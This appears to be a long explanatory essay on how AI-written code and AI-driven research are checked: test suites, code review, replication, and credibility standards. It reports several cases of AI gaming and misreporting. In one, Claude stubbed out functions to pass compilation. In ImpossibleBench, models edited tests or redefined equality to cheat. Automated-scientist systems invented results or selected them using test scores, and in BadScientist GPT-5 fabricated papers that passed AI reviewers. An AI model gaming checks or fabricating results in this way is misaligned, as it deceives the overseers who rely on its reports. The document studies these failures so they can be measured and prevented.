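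Planted faults are a reasonable but incomplete stand-in for real ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, a test that exposed the real fault also caught planted faults that the earlier tests had missed. For the other 27%, the mutation score would not have shown that a test was missing.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused crashes and leaks (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

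The main reference was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. The old code was a second reference, because the port followed it file by file and separate copies of Claude compared the two versions.

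The merged change added more than a million lines. Sumner read the translation rules and much of the new code side by side with the old, but he spent most of his time watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. At one point he found that Claude had met the goal of making the code compile by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins.

By early July, eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside an "assert" check always runs. Claude translated one such check into an almost identical Rust command, which the compiler removes from release builds along with everything inside it. The code inside also added a file to a list that Bun's development server uses to reload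 pages, so reloading worked in the debug build but sometimes failed in the release build.

Another regression came from a temporary value Claude had left in place. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more than that, but evidently no test checked a number that high.

Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines of Rust is one in 41,000 lines, which is impressively few. But the count includes only regressions found by then, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of those faults may have come from the Zig version, but more than a million checks had not exposed them.

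Lockwood (2026) was more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a tagged release, and the number of open code changes from its bot account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Many of these changes could be repairs to old bugs rather than signs of new ones, but people still had to decide what to do with them. The Rust version was already in wide use, though, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code was running on it. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

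### Stricter and weaker references

Andreas Kling used differential testing more strictly when he ported part of the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird browser. Willison quotes Kling as saying that he moved about 25,000 lines from C++ to Rust in two weeks with AI agents. Kling required the old and new versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reported no regressions. He could set this requirement because the code turns a program's text into a data structure and then into instructions, which a computer can compare exactly. Exact comparison would be much harder for a web server, whose output can depend on the time and the order in which requests arrive.

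GitHub also had an older program to compare with when it rebuilt the runtime for Copilot, its AI programming assistant. The runtime manages Copilot's sessions, tools and calls to language models. The port from TypeScript produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable* that existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, ran against the replacement code throughout.

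Stephen Toub led the port of the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). His colleagues reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. Toub spent about three weeks of his own time on the project, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). If he had spent all 120 of those working hours reading 100 lines an hour, he would have covered 12,000 lines, or 1.5% of the total.

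Sumner replaced all of Bun's Zig code at once, but GitHub's team replaced one component at a time, in 128 separate changes, and shipped 135 releases along the way. When something breaks, developers then have only a few recent changes to search. Replacing code gradually doesn't help with behaviour that no test covers and no user notices at first. Suppose the old runtime retried a failed connection three times, but nobody had written this down or tested it. The new one could give up after the first failure and still pass every test. According to Engineer's Codex, agents miss exactly this kind of hidden behaviour.

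The C compiler that Claude wrote in early 2026 was a new program, but it could be checked against existing C compilers. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen Claude agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. Carlini wrote the tests and the program that ran the agents, and mostly left the compiler code to them.

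Ordinary test suites gave the agents plenty of separate failures to work on. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all met the same failure and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini's solution was to use the GCC compiler as the reference:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, look for the fault in other files.
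3. If it doesn't, compile some of the selected files with GCC instead and try again, until few enough remain to show where the fault is.

Different agents could then look for different faults. Some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, so finding those took a further search.

The finished compiler could build Linux, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites that Carlini tried. Yet one of the first outside bug reports was that it couldn't compile "Hello, world", the program that beginners write first. On some computers it didn't find standard files that nearly every C program needs. Carlini also reported that the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off, a problem that a test comparing only outputs can't detect.

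A benchmark score is a weaker kind of reference. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, had a language model turn a 648,000-line Rust programming agent into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide the revisions. A good score shows that the new agent can complete the benchmark tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the two programs behave alike outside those tasks, particularly when one is a sixteenth the length of the other.

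### Software with nothing to compare it with

*Harness Engineering*, by ericfode, summarises OpenAI's account of a product that its engineers began in August 2025 with an empty repository. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven had AI agents write about a million lines, including documentation and tests. The engineers had no older version to show them what the correct outputs were. Reading every line at 100 lines an hour would have taken each of seven engineers nearly 14 hours every working day.

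Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests are not independent evidence if the same AI system writes both the tests and the code. One misreading could affect both, as with the rudder code and its checker. People then have to check whether the tests express what they wanted, which may be as hard as checking the code.

It helps to write tests from the requirements before prompting an AI system, but developers rarely do, according to a Sonar survey cited by Wang and colleagues. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in such findings, but this one is plausible because people often discover what they want from a new program only by trying an early version.

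### When code passes but isn't good enough

Benchmarks for AI-written code use tests to decide which answers are correct, so researchers can add tests and measure how many wrong answers had passed. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, about 80-fold. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong.

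The same thing happens with larger programs. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models repair real problems in open-source projects. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found in 2025 that 7.8% of the repairs it counted as correct failed the projects' full test suites. The benchmark had run only some of those tests.

Code can also pass every relevant test and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In a study METR reported in March 2026, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI-written changes failed to fix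 the problem or broke other code, and others were poorly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to the reviews. Newer agents would probably do better, and so would the same ones if they could revise their work.

Tests can also make AI systems look worse than they are. In February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that isn't in the problem description.

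AI-generated code may also be harder to maintain, but the controlled evidence for this is weak. Alenezi (2026), in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems*, summarises an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. Some developers wrote code with or without AI assistance, and others then extended it without AI. The second group took about as long and did about as well with either kind of code. People still guided the writing in that experiment, so the result may not apply to code that agents wrote mostly by themselves. Wang and colleagues found that agents' repairs on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than human ones, which gives reviewers more to read for the same result.

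### Systems that write code for the tests

Weak tests are a bigger problem when the system that writes the code can see them. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, measures how often models exploit such tests. The researchers took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, so any solution that passes must have broken the instructions.

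GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version of a benchmark based on SWE-bench. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test inputs, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. More capable models generally cheated more often.

How often models cheated depended heavily on the set-up. On a set of shorter problems, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from more than 90% to about 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made models worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer learn from their failures. Letting models read the tests but not edit them was a compromise that blocked only some ways of cheating.

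Later models differ widely in how often they cheat. In Vaid's experiments, one OpenAI model sometimes cheated even when it worked alone, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The problems and instructions differed from those in ImpossibleBench, so comparing the two doesn't show how quickly cheating has declined. Neither measures how often agents cheat when the tests are sound.

A developer can test the finished code more reliably by hiding some tests from the agent and running them once, at the end. If the code passes 99% of the visible tests but only 80% of similar hidden ones, it probably fits the visible tests too closely. The hidden tests lose much of their value once the agent has used their results to revise the code.

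### What reviewers catch

People who read code find faults that tests miss. In an experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby (1987), professional programmers found more faults by reading code than by testing it. But the programs were short, and the readers still missed many faults.

The speed of a review matters a good deal. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed records of programmers who reviewed their own work during a training course. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found a little more than half of the defects, and faster reviews found fewer, even after allowing for differences in ability. Reading the Copilot runtime at that speed would take at least 4,000 hours, or two working years, and would find perhaps half of the faults. SmartBear, which sells review software, recommends reading no more than 400 lines at a time, based on a study at Cisco. The exact limit deserves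 some caution because this is a vendor's study.

Reviewers also spread their attention unevenly across longer changes. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two faults in different files of a code change and asked 106 people to review it. The odds of finding one fault were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, but position made no difference for the other fault. The researchers also examined more than 200,000 real code changes and found that files near the top received more comments.

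Several experiments are relevant to automation complacency, also called automation bias. In a 2023 study of 47 people by Neil Perry and colleagues, those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect the same year among 58 students writing C. Having an assistant raised their rate of serious security bugs by at most 10%. Both studies used early models.

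Sanghak Oh and colleagues (2024) tested reviewers more directly by giving some of 30 professional developers an assistant set up to sometimes suggest insecure code. Those who could ask it for whole pieces of code were more likely to include insecure code in their programs than those who used a simpler completion tool or no tool, even though they could have rejected the suggestions. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

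Adding an AI reviewer can also shift people's attention. Rosalia Tufano and colleagues observed 29 experts reviewing programs and found that those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported more minor problems than experts working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

### How scientists check AI-written code

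Scientists who program often have neither a test suite nor a colleague who reviews their code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of one occasion when they used AI for programming. Of these researchers, 52.8% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

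Running code can reveal a crash or an absurd result, but it is much less useful when the code silently drops a tenth of the patients from a data set and produces a believable average. O'Brien and colleagues note that scientists who explore data or simulate something they can't observe often don't know what the right result looks like.

Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone. A scientist's statement that they checked the code is therefore weak evidence unless they also explain how they did so.

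The survey dates from summer 2025, and most of its respondents worked at American universities. Some may have done checks that they didn't mention, but 2% would have to be a very large undercount for the practice to be common.

### Making mistakes cheaper

Many developers reply that nobody needs to read everything, because a well-run project limits the damage from mistakes in unread code. Osmani once advised people to review every line of AI-written code, but he has changed his mind. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), he argues that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that AI agents can do much of the reading.

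The simplest improvement is to make smaller changes, which are easier to understand and undo, and which leave no file far down the list. But dividing 800,000 lines into smaller changes doesn't reduce the total to review. GitHub's 128 changes would average more than 6,000 lines each, well beyond what a person can review carefully in a day.

Reviewers can save far more time by grading changes by what could go wrong. A company might have two people read any change to payments or passwords, and rely on tests for changes to the help pages. But the grades are hard to assign. Bun's limit on stored filenames was a single number in an obscure part of the program, and a reviewer could easily have marked it low risk.

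Isolation makes the grades more trustworthy because it restricts what the low-risk code can do. If the code that formats reports has no access to the payment system, a mistake in it can't send money to the wrong person. Reviewers can then concentrate on the code that controls access. A programming language can also provide some isolation. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust are inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't rule out certain memory errors. At 100 lines an hour, someone could read those lines in 270 hours, compared with 7,800 hours for all the Rust code. They would also have to read some of the code around the blocks, since it can pass them bad values, and this review would find only memory errors.

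To limit the harm from faults that tests and review miss, a company can release a new version gradually and return to the previous one if needed, which is called rollback. Suppose a fault crashes one session in 10,000, and a company with a million sessions a day runs the new version in 1% of them. The chance of at least one crash is about 63% on the first day and more than 99.9% within a week. The company can then go back to the old version before most users have received the new one.

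This works well for crashes, which are easy to notice. If the fault instead adds the wrong tax to one invoice in 10,000, the same number of errors will occur, but perhaps nobody will report them for months. Returning to the old version also doesn't recover leaked passwords or correct invoices that customers have already paid.

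## AI-produced data analysis, simulation and experiments

A program can work as intended and still lead a scientist to a false conclusion. Suppose an AI system analyses the records of 1,000 patients and reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points. The code has no bugs, but the drug does nothing. The difference appeared because the clinic that saw the untreated patients used a faulty cuff that read 5 points too high.

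Nobody could discover this from the data file alone, because a working drug and a good cuff could have produced the same numbers. A checker that uses only the file must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. An empirical claim (a claim about what the world is like) therefore has no certificate like the two factors that show a number isn't prime. The evidence for it depends on how people gathered and analysed the data. Eigner and colleagues say their checking tools don't cover empirical claims that need validation against data.

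### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Scientists can re-check an empirical result in three ways. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check means running other reasonable analyses on the same data to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. Replication means testing the claim again with new data. Different fields use these names differently.

| Check | What changes | A mistake it could expose | What an AI system needs |
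|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing | The paper reports 5 points, but the code gives 3 | Computing time |
| Robustness | The analysis | The effect disappears if patients over 80 are included | More computing time |
| Replication | The data | The faulty cuff, if the new clinic uses a different one | New patients, instruments and weeks of waiting |

AI systems have become good at reproducing published results from the original code. In 2024 Zachary Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can rerun a paper's code and answer questions about the results. The best agent at the time solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved 95%, after researchers corrected some grading errors.

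They can also start from raw measurements. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and a contract laboratory's raw files on the identity and purity of a compound. Claude finished the identity and purity analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, respectively, and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This is good evidence that the laboratory interpreted its instruments' output correctly. However, Claude's result would still have matched the laboratory's if a technician had tested a purer sample than the one the customer received.

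Agents can also make mistakes when they collect data. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert reports asking several agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave them a tool that retrieves records by fixed rules. Engineers can validate such a tool, but Lotz and Wenzel point out that this doesn't validate the agent's decision about which tool to call and with what inputs.

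Replication usually provides the strongest evidence, but it is also where AI saves the least time. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies with new participants. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97% of the original studies, but were found in only 36% of the replications. An AI system might plan such a study in minutes, but people would still have to recruit the participants and wait for the results. The main exception is research in which the experiment is a computation, such as training a small model, because an agent can rerun it to produce new data.

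### Many analysts and one dataset

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a study in which 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. The teams were competent, but they made different reasonable choices, such as which other differences between players to adjust for.

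Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu did something similar with AI analysts in 2026, on three datasets. The results again varied widely, often by enough to reverse the conclusion. Changing the model, or the attitude the prompt told it to take towards the hypothesis, shifted the results even among analyses that an AI auditor had judged sound.

Readers should therefore give a single AI analysis less weight than its precise figures might lead them to. The most useful new check AI offers for empirical work is probably to run many analyses and report how much they differ. Organising 29 human teams to do this takes months, but an AI system can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon.

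AI-produced analysis also makes it easier to mislead people. If a drug has no effect and each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will show a significant result. Analyses of the same data aren't independent, so the real chance is lower, but a system that tries hundreds can usually find a significant result. In 2026 Samuel Asher and colleagues found that coding agents mostly resisted direct pressure to hunt for a significant result, but did so when the prompt presented the search as a responsible way to report uncertainty.

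The usual protection is to set the list of analyses before anyone sees a result, and then report all of them. Eigner and colleagues' audit applies the same idea to a single analysis by comparing the script with the paper's stated population, exclusions, statistical test and correction for multiple comparisons. Neither method would expose the faulty cuff, because every analysis would use its readings.

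### Outside tests of automated scientists

An "AI scientist" system carries out a whole research project, from choosing a hypothesis to writing the paper. Sakana AI released a well-known one, The AI Scientist, in 2024. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it, 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the papers contained invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Each paper cost between $6 and $15 to produce.

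Later systems were much better. In 2025, outside scientists checked 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, a system that analyses data and searches the literature. They judged 79% of the statements accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements based on data analysis and 82% for those about the literature, but only 58% for those that combined findings into an interpretation. The samples were small, and Kosmos's developers arranged the test. Still, a reader would also find the interpretations hardest to check by rerunning code.

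Robin, an AI system that Ali Essam Ghareeb and colleagues described in *Nature* in May 2026, includes laboratory work. Its agents search the literature, propose experiments, analyse what human scientists measure and suggest what to try next. The measurements can show that one of Robin's hypotheses is wrong, which more reading and writing might not.

Average accuracy doesn't show how such systems go wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four specific failures. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the task could not have been in the systems' training data.

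- **Choosing convenient benchmarks.** The systems had to pick 4 of 20 test datasets. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see earlier methods' scores, and 18% when it couldn't.
- **Data leakage**, or training on data reserved for the final test. The researchers found no case of this. They had mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a score well above 80% or 70% would be suspicious. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of 20 runs. It had often shrunk the dataset or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.
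- **Misusing measures of success.** Neither system seemed to pick whichever measure made it look better. But Agent Laboratory reported only one of two equally good measures in all 20 runs where that measure came first in the instructions. When the other came first, it usually reported both.
- **Selecting results after the fact**, or trying several versions and reporting one because it did well on the final test. Both systems did this.

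Selecting results this way can make a worthless method look good. Suppose 100 programs guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On average they get 50% right, but the luckiest will get about 54%. Anyone who sees only that program's score will probably think it has learned something.

To detect this, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project and recorded which one it chose to pursue or report. They then swapped the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and the version with the worst results had the best. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the version with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

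Both systems relied on models that are now old, and newer ones would probably avoid some of these mistakes. But a better model won't necessarily fix the selection problem. The part of the system that chose among the versions had access to the test scores, and a more capable model with the same access could still use them to choose. Developers can prevent this by withholding the scores until the system has chosen a version.

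### What logs and code add

Readers can seldom tell from a finished paper that its author tried 99 other versions. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues had another AI model check for each failure in 200 projects, half of which contained it. With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the system's logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For data leakage, accuracy rose from 46% to 80%.

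These figures support Luo and colleagues' recommendation that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. But the auditor is much too inaccurate for journals to accept or reject papers based on its results alone. With the full record, it found 78% of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 30% of the others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have one of these flaws. The auditor would flag about 78 of them and 270 of the other 900, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would be flawed. Editors who checked only the flagged papers would examine about 348 instead of 1,000, and would miss about 22 flawed ones.

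The researchers inserted some of the flaws by hand and altered the logs to match, so flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find. An audit also depends on the log being complete. If an agent runs 50 analyses on another machine and records only the last, the log will look as if it ran only one.

### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

Some groups have tried using AI systems to review papers as well as write them. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested AI review by having GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 made up the data, drew the graphs and used various tricks of presentation. Three other OpenAI models then reviewed the papers.

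The researchers set the pass mark so that the reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions, the acceptance rate at a leading AI conference in 2025. At that mark, the reviewers accepted 67% of the fabricated papers that claimed spectacular improvements, about twice the rate for real submissions. At a slightly lower mark, they accepted 82%. The other tricks worked less well, but even the least successful got 32% of papers accepted at the higher mark.

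The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about a paper and recommended it anyway. The most suspicious of the three gave passing scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had raised concerns about, depending on the trick. Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication didn't solve this. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. When its only task was to detect fabrication, the most suspicious model flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones.

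Current models would probably do better, but no reviewer can detect a forgery from the text alone if the forger has chosen numbers that a real experiment might have produced. This also applies to human reviewers, whom Jiang and colleagues did not test. A reviewer who can rerun the code on the original data has a better chance, although a forger can invent the data as well.

AI reviewing is already common. In November 2025, Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. Lotz and Wenzel describe a safer use at the same conference, where authors can get an AI review when they submit and decide what to do about it. Authors know whether their experiments took place, so the AI reviewer only has to be right often enough to be useful.

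Invented references are easier to catch. William Walters and Esther Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 wrote from memory did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Gogovi puts the error rate for such references at 30–50%, but that estimate also comes from older studies. In January 2026 GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, reported 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference. Human reviewers had approved all 51 papers, which were about 1% of the total.

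Software can check within minutes whether every reference in a paper exists, so conferences have little excuse for missing ones that don't. Lotz and Wenzel consider references that exist but don't support the claim the more common problem now, and finding those means reading the sources. Even a paper whose references are all correct may report an experiment that was never run.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

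On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The announcement combined several claims that need quite different evidence.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how AI agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent examined the raw DNA beside an enzyme gene and found a row of evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared the enzyme with known families, searched the literature and passed the case on for human review.

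Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic compared the system to CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA and which is now the basis of a gene-editing technology.

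| Claim | What could settle it | What was known by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the enzyme gene | Looking up the DNA sequences | Anthropic and the Copenhagen team both reported them |
| Nobody had published the system before | A literature search could disprove this but not prove it | Anthropic knew of no earlier publication |
| The virus makes RNA from the array | A laboratory test | Yes, during infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria |
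| The enzyme is active | A laboratory test | Not shown |
| The system has a particular function | Further experiments | Unknown |
| Claude found it with little human direction | A full record of the process | Anthropic's own accounts differed |
| Claude had not learned about it from other scientists | Records of what the model was trained on | Anthropic denied training on users' conversations |

The first claim almost has a certificate, because anyone with the sequences can count the repeats without trusting Claude, just as anyone can check the points on an elliptic curve. But counting the repeats confirms only what is in the database. The laboratory test also showed that the virus makes separate pieces of RNA from the array, so the repeats are not just inactive DNA.

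Neither result shows what the system does. To find out, scientists might remove the array from a virus and see what changes, or mix the purified enzyme with RNA and test whether it makes DNA. Many biologists thought learning the system's function was the important part. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. On that view, ART was a promising lead. That fits the assessment of Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read the technical report for Anthropic and said that ART deserved further investigation.

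The dispute with researchers in Copenhagen was about credit and how Claude came to notice the repeats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects the main statements. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. They had published none of it, but they used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*.

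Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which the agent examines the DNA and recognises the repeats. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is reasonable evidence that Claude could spot the pattern by itself, but a transcript can't show whether something the model learned in training led it to look more closely at that gene. Only the training records could settle that, and outsiders don't have them.

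Anthropic's documents are hard to reconcile on how much people guided the work. Bot Mutiny reports that the announcement limited the scientists' role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says that the search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Both documents agree that people did not steer the search itself. An outsider with the complete prompts and logs could check that and see how promising the other 19 finalists looked.

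This argument matters for judging whether Claude can make discoveries without help. The case is much weaker evidence of that if the model had already learned about the enzymes or if people pointed it towards them. Most of the argument is irrelevant to studying ART, because the repeats exist regardless of who saw them first.

### How simulations earn credibility

Engineers have long had to decide how much evidence is enough to rely on a model they can't fully validate. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for computer models used in developing medical devices. Under this standard, a model needs to be credible enough for one stated use, not credible in general.

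Suppose a company simulates how a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, bends with each heartbeat. It wants to know whether any size of the stent will crack within ten years. Under V&V 40, its engineers state that question and exactly how they will use the simulation to answer it. They then assess the model's risk, which depends on two things:

- the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence;
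- the consequence of a wrong decision, such as harm to a patient.

If the simulation only picks the size most likely to crack, and the company then tests that size on a machine, the simulation's influence is moderate. If it replaces the machine tests, its influence is high and the company needs much stronger evidence. That evidence has to cover whether the program solves its equations accurately, whether its predictions match physical measurements, and whether those measurements resemble the intended use. Even a perfect match with measurements from a straight artery may be weak evidence for predictions about a curved one. The standard sets no universal pass mark, so engineers have to justify how much evidence they consider enough.

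The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted this approach for AI in draft guidance that it published in January 2025. The draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence people will use.
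3. Assess the risk from the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

If it isn't, the company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, collect more data on its performance, change it or give it a smaller role. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The model's risk is high because it alone decides and a mistake could kill someone. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, including matching the evidence to the risk.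 FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies, even in its final form.

### Applying this to research agents

Matching the evidence required to the risk works well for a research agent's output, provided that people assess each decision separately. If a laboratory uses the ART finding to choose its next experiment, a mistake might waste a few weeks, so the database evidence is enough. If a company wanted to use the enzyme in a treatment, the same finding would need years of further tests. Independent evidence helps in both cases because people then rely less on the agent.

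The framework is harder to apply to the agent itself, because V&V 40 and the FDA's draft both require a defined use. An open-ended agent may analyse a clinical trial and then virus genomes, and good results on one task are weak evidence that it will do the other well. The FDA's draft also excludes drug discovery, where companies are likely to use such agents most freely.

New findings are also hard to validate. Engineers can compare a simulated stent with a real one, but when an agent reports something new, there may be no earlier measurement to compare it with. Testing the agent on known discoveries helps only if they weren't in its training data. Someone eventually has to make a new measurement, which takes as long as it did before AI agents.

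An agent's influence on a decision can also be difficult to limit. A simulation usually provides one of several pieces of evidence, but an agent may choose the data, discard some of them, select the analysis and write the summary that people use to decide. A committee that reads five reports might think it has five independent sources of evidence when the same agent selected the data for all of them. At least one report should use data that the agent neither chose nor processed.

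The consequences of a mistake can also change after publication. An analysis that a scientist ran to choose between two experiments might later be used in a review of treatments, where an error could harm patients. The evidence that was enough for the first use is not enough for the second, so whoever relies on the analysis for the new purpose has to assess it again.

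## Research whose errors appear late or never

Scientists can be wrong about an enzyme for a while without much harm, and a later measurement can correct them. But some decisions have to be made before a correction could arrive, and some mistakes are never corrected.

Checking can fail for four reasons. People may not agree on what a right answer would be, or they may have to act on an answer before anyone can test it. Mistakes may occur too rarely or emerge too slowly for anyone to observe them. Reviewers may be unable to tell good work from work that is only persuasive.

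The main trouble with a forecast is that people have to act before they can check it. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that a town's population will pass 50,000 by 2036, and the town has to decide this year whether to build a school. Everyone agrees on what to count, and someone can count it in 2036. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that such questions have a true answer, but people can't see it when they have to judge the work. Even the 2036 count won't settle whether 70% was right, since such forecasts should fail three times in ten. The town could look at the system's record, but a record of ten-year forecasts takes ten years to build. Carlsmith suggests training a system only on data up to an earlier date and asking it about what has happened since, which is quicker but expensive.

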